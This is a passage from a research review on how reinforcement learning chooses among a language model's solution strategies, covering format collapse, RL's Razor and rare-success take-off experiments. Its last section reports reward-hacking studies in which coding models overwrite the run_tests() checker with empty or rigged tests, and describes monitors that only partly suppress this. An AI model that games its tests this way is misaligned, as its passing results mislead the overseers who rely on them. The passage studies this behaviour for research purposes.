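Barzdukas and colleagues built the policies into the model, gave them names that appear at the start of each output, and made sure that each followed its rule almost perfectly. RL then only had to change which policy the model used. Ordinary pretraining may not produce such separate policies, and RL on an ordinary model can change how the model carries out a strategy as well as how often it uses that strategy. The researchers call their construction deliberately simple and present it as an existence proof. They could remove most of the artificial features one at a time but found it hard to remove them all at once. Models that learn competing solution formats during pretraining allow a less artificial test.

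Geodesic also says its own equations "definitely aren't proof" that language models will behave this way. One of the experiments it proposes would test amplification properly. Researchers would teach a model a habit that doesn't affect reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins", and vary how often the model shows it before RL begins. If the softmax model is a good guide, habits that start out common should become more common during training, and those that start out rare should become rarer.

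## Small models pretrained on known text: which solution format survives

Barzdukas and colleagues planted their policies by hand, so they knew which ones RL could reinforce. Researchers who study released models usually don't know this, because developers rarely publish the pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models from scratch on public mathematics datasets whose solutions have recognisable formats. They then ran RL and counted how often each format appeared. In most runs one format took over almost completely, and it was not always the one you would predict from a simple rule.

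### How the formats were told apart

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Almost every pretraining mixture contained two collections of mathematical text and code, FineMath-3+ and Algebraic-Stack. To these the researchers added one or more sets of problems with worked solutions:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, which GPT-3.5 solved by writing short Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, which the model Mixtral-8x7B solved with code placed between special tags.
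- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, which Llama 3.1 405B solved in ordinary language.

Every TinyGSM function has the same name, and every OpenMathInstruct1 solution uses the same tags, so a text search can identify both. The researchers counted everything else as natural language, so some of the text in that category may not closely resemble OpenMathInstruct2.

The questions for RL came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the format. Most runs used PPO with eight rollouts per question, a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) and ten passes (epochs) over the questions.

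### Which format won

The 150M model pretrained on all three problem sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM code within the first epoch, which was also when its accuracy rose most. Pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, fell slightly by the end of training.

| Model size | Problem sets in pretraining | Winner after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | All three | TinyGSM code |
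| 150M | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code |
| 150M | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
| 150M | TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
| 150M | TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| 1B | All three | Natural language |
| 1B | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | Natural language |

The paper gives conflicting results for a 1B model pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1. According to the appendix text, natural language prevailed, but according to a figure caption, OpenMathInstruct1 code did. In both accounts TinyGSM did not prevail, although it had in the 150M model with the same pretraining data.

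The most common format did not always win. With four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the 150M model began RL with 62% of its solutions in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but still ended up writing TinyGSM code. The mixture model of the previous section can account for this. In that model, one format gains on another when its share of the outputs multiplied by its advantage is larger. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this rule for any two outcomes. A format that produces most of the outputs pulls the average reward towards its own accuracy, which leaves it with little advantage. If the remaining 10% of outputs always failed, TinyGSM would gain on the more common format once its accuracy was about 9% higher in relative terms, for example 33% against 30%.

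The eight-pass run does not fit this account. The formats started with similar shares, and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but the model converged to OpenMathInstruct1 code. It ended with lower accuracy than the four-pass model and got worse late in training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of RL. The random seed might explain the result, since the paper reports no repeated seeds. However, when the researchers used GRPO instead of PPO, each of the two checkpoints led to the same winning format as before. The checkpoint is therefore a more likely cause than the seed, though the evidence is only two matching pairs of runs.

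The larger models' results are even harder to explain as a choice among fixed options. In the 1B model trained on all three sets, natural language started as the rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM. If RL only changed how often the model used each format, natural language would have become rarer relative to TinyGSM, not more common. Most likely, RL also changed the formats themselves, improving the model's natural-language solutions faster than its code. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar, that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in words, whereas a small one relies on simple, predictable code. If so, starting accuracy is a poor guide to which format will survive when one has more room to improve than another.

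One 150M model was pretrained only on TinyGSM, so it had no other dataset's format to switch to. RL still made its outputs more uniform. Before RL, the model mixed two styles of quotation mark around the text that restates the problem, and afterward it used one style consistently. The two styles were exactly tied, since quotation marks don't affect whether the answer is correct. Repeated runs would be needed to find out whether another seed would have settled on the other style.

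### The KL penalty and the choice of algorithm

Raising PPO's KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 let some natural-language solutions survive in the 150M model pretrained on all three sets. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable instead of falling. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001. In theory, even a weak penalty fixes the ratio between equally good outputs, so these runs support the earlier point that training need not reach the theoretical optimum.

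GRPO also favoured one format, but less smoothly. In one run the model was moving towards natural language when it abruptly switched to TinyGSM. Accuracy dropped during the switch and then recovered. GRPO also converged to TinyGSM at the higher KL coefficient, where PPO had kept some variety. Zhao and colleagues think the two differ here because their PPO code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code adds it to the loss.

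Expert iteration made one format much less dominant than PPO did. The researchers sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept the correct ones and trained the original model to imitate them. In each later round, they sampled new solutions from the latest model but restarted training from the original weights. After three rounds, the models had only a mild preference for one format. They were also less accurate than after PPO. A model pretrained with eight passes over TinyGSM stayed below 45% on GSM8K, compared with almost 60% after PPO. The restarts may explain both results, since they prevent a preference from building up in the weights across rounds.

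### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a general rule for which solution RL reaches. In *RL's Razor*, they argue that on-policy RL (RL on outputs sampled from the current model) favours the policy closest to the starting checkpoint in KL divergence, among all those that solve the new task.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the closest policy that always succeeds has a simple form:

$$\pi^\dagger(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/\pi_0(S) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

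where π₀ is the starting policy and π₀(S) is its probability of success. This is also the policy that the KL-penalised optimum approaches as its penalty shrinks. Two equally good solutions that started at 60:40 end at 60:40, so the rule leaves ties exactly where it found them. It also has only one answer for each checkpoint, which means that different seeds should agree.

This precise version doesn't match the format experiments. It implies that each format's final share should be proportional to its starting share times its accuracy. If all questions are treated alike, TinyGSM would have to be about 20 times as accurate as OpenMathInstruct1 for the ratio between them to go from 28:62 to 90:10. In the 1B model, natural language should have stayed less common than TinyGSM, but it became more common.

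The reason is that the proof requires the fitting errors over all of training to have a finite sum, and ordinary gradient steps on a softmax policy break this condition. Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient training as repeatedly keeping only the current policy's successful outputs and then fitting the policy to them. If every fit is exact, the process ends at π†, and the proof also allows imperfect fits that meet the condition. With ordinary gradient steps, the error at each step is at least as large as the remaining failure rate, because the target contains only successful outputs. That rate shrinks only as 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all steps grows without limit. The errors therefore keep accumulating, and an early lead can grow. Under the natural gradient, the ratio would stay constant. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that neural networks do not generally satisfy their assumptions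 and may not reach the closest solution exactly.

Their experiments support a looser claim, that RL stays closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO with no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks much less than supervised fine-tuning did. To find out why, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from successes used the model's own samples. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, which contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones, used fixed answers. Both methods that used the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model, measured by KL divergence, at the same accuracy. Sampling from the model therefore seems to matter more for staying close to it than learning from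 mistakes does.

A small experiment with handwritten digits addresses the question of ties more directly. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so each image had five correct answers. Across methods, KL divergence from the starting network predicted how much of another task the trained network forgot, with an R² of 0.96 (0.71 in the language-model experiments). The researchers also computed the perfect solution closest to the starting network and trained a network to imitate it. This network forgot less than the ones trained with RL. If KL determines forgetting, RL came near that solution but did not reach it.

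Two later papers narrow the rule. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a method that samples from the current model but trains it to imitate a teacher with extra context, and proves that this generally moves the model further than the task requires. On-policy sampling is therefore not enough by itself; the target also has to come from the reward. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old model on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data resembles the old data.

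### When RL keeps two strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where RL kept two strategies and learned when to use each. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and an artificial arithmetic with 11 numbers. Each prompt assigns new symbols to the numbers, so the model cannot rely on sums it has memorised.

There were two types of problem and two strategies for solving them. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number. Forward reasoning follows the operations in order, which suits evaluation but leaves an equation to solve in an inversion problem. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes each operation, which suits inversion but is awkward for evaluation.

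The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 worked solutions to problems of two to five steps. The solutions were all forward for one version, all backward for another, and a random mixture of both for the third. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after RL.

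| Strategies in the worked solutions | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that could use both strategies at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Its accuracy kept rising long after that, as it got better at carrying out each strategy. All three seeds gave this result, each starting from its own fine-tuned checkpoint.

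The two papers seem to disagree because their tasks reward different things. In the arithmetic task, neither strategy works well on every problem. A model that always reasoned forward would score about 58%, while one that matches its strategy to the problem can score above 95%, and the wording of each prompt shows which type of problem it is. In the format experiments, every prompt was a grade-school word problem that both code and prose could solve, so a model had little to gain from switching between them. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so it can push the model towards different strategies on different prompts when the rewards differ. When one format does at least as well on nearly every prompt, GRPO pushes the model towards that format throughout, and it comes to dominate.

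This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the two strategies equal weight in a short fine-tuning stage and used a KL penalty of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues mixed very unequal amounts of data into pretraining and usually used a penalty of 0.001. A direct test would give the format-trained models some questions that only code can solve and others that only prose can.

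Hyperparameters also seem to matter. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, the two-strategy model's final reward fell from 97% to 54%, close to what the single-strategy models earned. That is consistent with the model settling on one strategy, but the paper reports only the reward for this run, not the strategies the model used. Doubling the KL coefficient to 0.1 at the same high learning rate brought the reward back up to 96%. With groups of 16 rollouts instead of eight, the reward at that learning rate was about 52% at either KL setting.

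Counting strategies across a whole test set can also mislead. In another experiment, 90% of the RL problems were evaluation problems, and the share of forward reasoning rose to match. The model was still matching its strategy to the problem, but the overall share alone could suggest that forward reasoning was replacing the other strategy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies appear during RL. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on a task models solve through chains of small reductions, RL did produce larger combined steps that the pretrained model did not already have as strategies. This happened reliably only when pretraining had strengthened the right local patterns among the small steps. A control model that had seen such steps about as often, but without those patterns, did not develop the new strategies in the same way. RL can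 therefore draw on parts of strategies in a checkpoint as well as complete ones.

### Starting RL at different points in pretraining

The experiments described so far began RL after pretraining had finished. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested starting it earlier. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way and ran GRPO from each one, with 32 rollouts per question. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it matched the usual pipeline of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.

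Supervised fine-tuning considerably raised pass@32, the share of questions the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Subsequent RL raised single-attempt accuracy further but slightly lowered pass@32. RL applied directly to the pretrained checkpoint raised both. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model has already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refines those, while a model that hasn't seen them has to find its own.

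That hypothesis could also explain why pass@64 fell slightly in the format experiments, even though those models had no separate fine-tuning stage. All three of their problem sets drew on GSM8K training questions, so the pretraining data included many similar solutions. A rise in pass@32 shows that correct answers became easier to find, but 32 attempts is a modest number, and the original model might have found some of those answers in thousands of attempts.

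On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, direct RL scored below the usual pipeline throughout pretraining. Using a 4B model raised the scores but not the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining increased the gain from RL and narrowed the gap to the usual pipeline.

Results from the early checkpoints also varied with the seed, and some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve. For example, two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical training rewards, but their rewards on held-out questions diverged partway through training. One run improved substantially on GSM8K in both pass@1 and pass@32. The other earned a held-out reward of only 10%, all from a small bonus for correct formatting, and its pass@32 on GSM8K got worse. What the failing run learned earned reward on the training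 questions but didn't carry over to new ones, and this wasn't visible in its training rewards.

This dependence on the seed had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. Bansal and colleagues do not identify what caused it or say how many seeds failed. A weak checkpoint rarely produces correct answers, so a few lucky or unlucky samples may have more influence on what it learns. The main results for the early checkpoints come from successful runs, so the rise to 18% shows what RL can achieve from that checkpoint but may overstate what a typical run would achieve.

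## A puzzle that each run learns completely or not at all

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, some runs from weak checkpoints improved and others failed, perhaps because a few lucky samples determined what each run learned. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues studied this kind of luck in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), using a setting where they could calculate how often a success should occur. They wrote a puzzle game, pretrained small models only on that game, and did more than 1,500 RL runs. When a useful action was rare at the start, a run usually learned it in every situation or in none.

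### The key and the hammer

In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, might come with a key and a hammer. The key is the chest's default tool and works 80% of the time, while the hammer does nothing. In a small share of games, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so a player whose key fails can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. The game has 39 rules, each linking an obstacle to its default tool. The researchers tested nine and used the other 30 as filler.

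Let ν be the probability that a lock has changed. After the key has failed k times, Bayes' rule gives the probability b that this lock is one of the changed ones:

$$b(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

where 0.2 is the chance that the key fails on an ordinary chest. With ν = 0.05, the belief starts at 5% and rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one attempt remains, the key wins with probability 0.8(1 − b) and the hammer with probability b. The hammer is therefore the better choice once b exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, which happens after the second failure.

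A scripted Bayesian player wrote the pretraining games, 9 million for each model. It always began with the key, and after k failures it switched to the hammer with probability b(k). A model that imitated it perfectly would do the same. To measure this, the researchers placed a model at a point where the key had failed k times and computed the probabilities of its next action exactly, without sampling. The switch probability is

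$$s(k) = \frac{p(\text{hammer})}{p(\text{hammer}) + p(\text{key})}$$

For rules that change 5% of the time, the pretrained models switched with a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, which almost exactly matches the ideal belief that the rule has changed.

The RL stage used GRPO without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it left the room within a limit of four to seven moves, and 0 otherwise. RL lowered the probability of switching to the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better choice. It raised the probability from 56% to 77% after two failures, when the hammer is better, even though the key earns most of the rewards. Decisions moved toward the better choice in all six combinations of reward and group size that the researchers tried. The outcome did not depend much on the RL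 settings as long as the pretrained models already used the hammer fairly often.

### All nine rules or none

To make switching rare, the researchers replaced most of the pretraining games with games by a second scripted player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times, too late for a switch to help within the move limit. They tried seven levels of rarity, ranging from a switch in one of every 23 decisions after two failures to one in every 23,000. At each level they trained ten base models and ran RL on each separately with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, for a total of 210 runs of 102,400 attempts each.

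A rule counted as learned if its switch probability after two or three failures rose by more than five percentage points, beyond measurement noise. A run took off if it learned more than half of the nine rules. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine and 19 learned some but not all. If each rule had an independent, even chance of being learned, about one run in 256 would learn all nine or none.

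Luck does not explain all 138 failures. None of the 90 runs at the three levels where switching was rarest learned the puzzle. RL made switching even rarer in these runs, because using the key kept earning reward and the model hardly ever tried the hammer. At the other four levels, some runs succeeded and others failed. For example, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at the level where switching was most frequent: nine of ten with groups of 4, nine of ten with groups of 16, and three of ten with groups of 64.

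Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues write that it "looks like chance" which runs take off, but their design can't fully separate chance from the effect of the starting checkpoint. The ten runs in each setting used different pretraining games, base models and RL seeds. The same base model sometimes took off with one group size and not with another, which suggests that the checkpoint alone didn't determine the outcome. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often each outcome occurs.

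### Why one skill covers every rule

In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during RL, yet its switch probability for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This could not happen if the model stored a separate habit for each obstacle, but it could if the model learned a single routine, "if the default tool fails, try the other one". Such a routine would work for all 39 rules because they have the same structure, and the alternative tool for one obstacle is always the default tool for another. Succeeding with the hammer on a chest would strengthen the routine, making the model more likely to switch tools when the torch fails to melt an ice wall. The routine would also explain why few runs learned only some of the rules, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers have not looked for it inside the models.

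Correct answers to real problems don't always have so much in common, so one can earn reward without teaching the model a skill it can reuse. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems, with three runs for each. Of the problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time, between 17% and 30%, depending on the model, earned some reward during training but remained below 10% in all three runs. These problems still lagged behind when every group of eight answers included a correct one, reused from earlier if necessary. The correct answers to them produced updates that had little in common with those from other problems, and the reasoning behind the answers was often wrong.

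### Counting successful groups

A group can teach the model to use the hammer only if at least one of its attempts switches and wins. Let q be the chance that a single attempt does so after two or three failures, measured on the base model before RL. A group of N attempts then contains such a win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups:

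$$D = \sum_{\text{groups}} \left[\,1 - (1-q)^N\,\right]$$

On an unchanged chest q is zero, because the hammer does nothing there. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted the following curve to 400 runs:

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-5.75\,+\,3.47\log_{10} D}\right)$$

According to this curve, a run's chance of taking off is about 10% when D is 10, 50% when D is 35, and 90% when D is 80.

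Here is an illustrative example, with made-up values for a run of 102,400 attempts. Suppose that 5% of chests have changed and that each attempt on a changed chest has a 3% chance of switching and winning. About 154 attempts should then win with the hammer, whatever the group size. The number of successful groups is very different:

| Group size | Groups on changed chests | Chance that such a group succeeds | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off |
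|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 11.5% | 147 | over 99% |
| 16 | 320 | 38.6% | 123 | 99% |
| 64 | 80 | 85.8% | 69 | 84% |
| 256 | 20 | nearly 100% | 20 | 25% |

With groups of 256, the wins are concentrated in the same 20 groups. In the actual experiments with the most frequent switching, one of ten runs learned the puzzle with groups of 256, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4.

It's not obvious why groups should matter more than attempts. For this version of GRPO, the average update from a group of N attempts is (N − 1)/N times the exact gradient, so larger groups should do slightly better when the number of attempts per step is the same. The researchers' explanation is that a second winner adds little because the group already pushes the model toward the hammer. This fits AdamW, the optimiser in most of their runs, which evens out the size of updates so that eight winners don't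 move the weights eight times as far as one. But counting groups also worked better than counting attempts under plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale updates this way. The pattern has been observed but not yet derived from theory.

### Repeats, larger budgets and restarts

The researchers next tested whether repeating a problem gives a run another chance to learn. When they showed 400 chests once each, in groups of 256, one of ten runs learned the puzzle. When they showed the same 400 chests eight times each, all ten did. Longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. With 1,600 chests shown once each, six of ten runs learned the puzzle over the usual number of steps, and six of ten also did when the chests were spread over four times as many steps.

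Repetition even helped more than the count predicts, so the count is a lower bound for repeated problems. Another test, with groups of 4, kept the number of groups fixed but used fewer chests, each shown more often. The count predicts about six take-offs in ten at every level of repetition, but there were 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 when each chest appeared 1, 4, 8, 32 and 64 times. The count uses the model's success rate before training, which can change as training proceeds. After 100 steps with each chest shown eight times, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on those chests and about 2.5-fold on new ones. Without repeats, the chance on new chests had fallen to 0.7 times its starting value.

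Whether a run took off also depended on its budget of attempts. When the pretraining games showed the switch in one of 232 decisions, no run took off at the original budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as many attempts. The fitted curve gives 15.1, but the researchers used these runs to fit it, so the match is not an independent test of the curve. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of taking off. The budget might similarly affect whether a coding model learns a cheat that it has to find by chance before RL can reinforce it.

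Restarting was a poor use of attempts. Out of ten seeds, nine took off when the whole budget went into one run. When the researchers split it into two, four or eight runs from the same base model, the number of seeds with at least one take-off fell to seven, five and three. The fitted curve has this property too. It can be rewritten as

$$P(\text{take-off}) = 1 - \exp(-0.0032\,D^{1.5})$$

If every successful group had the same independent chance of triggering take-off, the exponent would be 1 and splitting the budget would do no harm. An exponent of 1.5 means that successes contribute more to take-off when they occur in the same run, presumably because each one makes the next more likely.

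Of 30 runs that had not taken off, 21 did so when training continued. Nine of ten runs from the base model took off with the same amount of additional training, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance. Many of the failed runs had therefore stopped on a plateau rather than settled permanently on the key. Comparing the runs at the usual 200 steps would make the two groups look like two final solutions, when one was partly an unfinished version of the other.

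### Other recipes and larger models

The researchers then repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the training recipe, making 910 runs including those with the original recipe. They varied the learning rate, optimiser, model size and form of GRPO. In every setting, the number of successful groups predicted take-off better than the number of winning attempts or distinct problems. However, the number of successful groups a run needed depended on the recipe. Lower learning rates and plain gradient descent raised it two- to threefold. A strong KL penalty raised it by about half, as did dividing advantages by the standard deviation, but runs that combined the two needed about as many as the original recipe. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, made no detectable difference.

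A single curve fitted to all these runs could predict a setting between others, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. A developer with a different task therefore cannot assume that 35 successful groups will give even odds. The game uses a very simple artificial language, and even the largest model is tiny by current standards. The researchers tried the game on the much larger OLMo-3-7B, but its final version won only 60% of ordinary games, losing mostly because of invalid replies. They have not yet run RL on this model.

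Other controlled experiments also show that a model needs some successes to start with. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic problems with different story settings. When simple problems in a second setting made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not extend the model's skill to that setting. RL succeeded when the share was 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models that reliably performed every step of a task could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during RL. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions made RL work.

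A model that has never solved a problem in testing may still solve it in training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some mathematics problems became solvable during ordinary RL even though the base model had failed all 256 attempts. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, but a long enough training run could still produce a success to reinforce.

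The advantage of small groups carries over less clearly to other settings. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that the best group size grew with the total number of attempts. On hard problems, smaller groups gave a higher average reward for the same compute, while training with larger groups led models to solve more distinct problems. They attribute much of the value of large groups to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. In the key-and-hammer game, progress on one rule helps with all the others, which may be why small groups did so well there.

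### When partial progress earns reward

All of these counts apply to rewards that give an attempt either full credit or none. If the reward gives partial credit, a group with no complete success can still contain better and worse attempts, and the model can learn from the difference. Clay and colleagues call this a dense reward. The dense reward that brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50% in their film-quotation experiment gave more credit to outputs that needed fewer single-character edits to match the target.

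The researchers then used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one competition mathematics problem. For the dense reward, a larger model checked each solution for five intermediate steps and gave more credit for the later ones, up to a total of 0.6. A correct final answer scored 1. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before RL, 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training with the dense reward. Some of its new solutions combined partial steps differently from the worked solution the researchers had used to train another version of the model.

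Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model. The mathematics result only partly supports this, since at a success rate of 3.9%, more than a quarter of groups of eight would contain a correct answer. They also built the reward by hand for a single problem. When they first trained the model away from the correct answer, its average reward under the dense scheme rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer. Qwen3-8B, which started with a 0% chance of producing the quotation, did not learn it with either reward.

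*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger case, using programming puzzles in an invented language. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and RL that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers therefore first rewarded the model for the fraction of test cases its program passed. This warm-up raised the share of attempts that fully solved a puzzle from zero to less than 1%. After that, they rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate changed little for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The same warm-up produced no complete solutions on a harder family of puzzles.

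Partial credit also doesn't help if it is calculated from successes the model never has. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find a path through a graph with ten branches, and at first it never succeeded. They tried two methods that score each step by how often attempts succeed from that point on. Neither worked, because no attempt succeeded and so every step got the same score. Scores estimated with a stronger model did provide a signal, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters or words.

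Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, let ordinary RL solve the problem. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation. In a simplified transformer, progress on easier problems makes slightly harder ones learnable, while large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. The easier problems must require the same skill, though. When Prakash and Buvanesh instead added graphs with only two branches, the model often checked two branches and then guessed, which worked on the easy graphs but failed on the hard ones.

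## Coding tasks with a loophole: when and whether runs start to cheat

A coding model can stumble on a cheat that RL then reinforces, just as the small models in the key-and-hammer game had to stumble on a useful action before RL could reinforce it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies a coding environment in which a model earns full reward either by solving a problem or by replacing the function that tests its solution. The researchers published their first results from an earlier version in December 2025. Another team has since trained about 300 models with the same loophole, enough to show how widely runs of one recipe can vary.

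### A test function that the model can replace

Each prompt contains a medium or hard problem from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function or suggest changing it. If the model's answer defines a function with the same name, it replaces the original, and the checker runs the model's tests instead of the real ones.

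A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing whatever tests the checker runs. A correct solution and a successful cheat both earn 3.5, while an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. The researchers also run the real tests in the background to distinguish correct solutions from cheats. They count an output as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones, and separately count outputs that replace the tests but also solve the problem.

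Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained to answer without written reasoning. Each GRPO step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 problems. Before training, the model solved the training problems in about 20% of attempts, and it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its outputs. At that rate, a hack or attempted hack appears about once every four or five training steps.

In the 2025 experiments, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps in every run without countermeasures. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked on 79% of test problems. On another 14%, they replaced the tests even though their solution was correct. The researchers renamed the test function for this evaluation, so the models had not just memorised "run_tests". In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) report similar final rates from a LeetCode environment with a loophole, 79.0%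 for Qwen3-4B and 75.2% for the larger Qwen3-8B.

The models cheated in several ways. Some test functions were empty, and others printed results without checking them. Some checked only the simplest examples from the problem statement, or a few cases whose answers the model had hard-coded in its solution. Other tests expected the solution's wrong answers, or used a checking function that never raised an error. All of these methods earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one a run learns.

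GRPO reinforces the hack more strongly on hard problems because it scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. If a group of 16 contains one hack and 15 honest failures, the hack's advantage is about 3.9. If seven of the other rollouts are correct, it is 1.0. If all 15 are correct, it is zero because every rollout has the same reward. The hack therefore spreads mainly through problems that the model can't solve, as in the toy model of honest work against a hack.

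### Two outcomes under imperfect countermeasures

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers also tried to suppress the hack. A monitor flagged suspected hacks, and training either penalised the flagged rollouts or discarded them. The researchers built random errors into some monitors and used realistic detectors for others, such as a second language model acting as judge. They ran each combination with three seeds.

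In most runs, either the countermeasure suppressed hacking completely or hacking broke out and reached 40–60% of test problems. With penalties from a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the hacking rate averaged 15% across three runs, but hacking had broken out in only one of them and no run was close to the average. Hacking broke out in two of the three runs that discarded rollouts based on the judge's verdicts. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that discarded rollouts and in one that used penalties.

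The researchers concluded that a single run would often have misled them. Three runs are still few, because a countermeasure that fails in a third of runs has about a 30% chance of showing no failures in three.

The same caution applies to some of their side experiments, which they ran only once per setting. In one, the prompt explained that run_tests() checks each case and raises an error if any fails. The resulting model hacked on about 21% of problems instead of 79%. The drop may be due to the clearer wording or to the random seed.

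### Late starters and runs that never start

A run that has not cheated by its last step may never cheat, or it may start later with more training. The countermeasure runs all stopped at 200 steps, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

In 2026, Wong and colleagues trained ten seeds per setting for 400 steps. On the standard problems, all ten runs without countermeasures exploited the loophole, though they started at different points in training.

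Wong and colleagues also trained the model on an equally large set of easier problems, on which it initially got 49% of its attempts right instead of 20%. Only six of ten runs hacked, and hacking began 70 steps later on average. To check whether the other four were just slow, the researchers extended all ten runs to 800 steps, but each seed's hacking rate on the test problems barely changed.

This is the best evidence here that runs of one recipe can end in different states. In the key-and-hammer game, most unsuccessful runs learned the puzzle when training continued. However, a policy that almost never samples the hack could still find it long after step 800, and the toy model predicts very long delays when a higher-reward action is rare. The difference between finding the hack late and never finding it may matter little to a developer who plans to stop at 400 or 800 steps.

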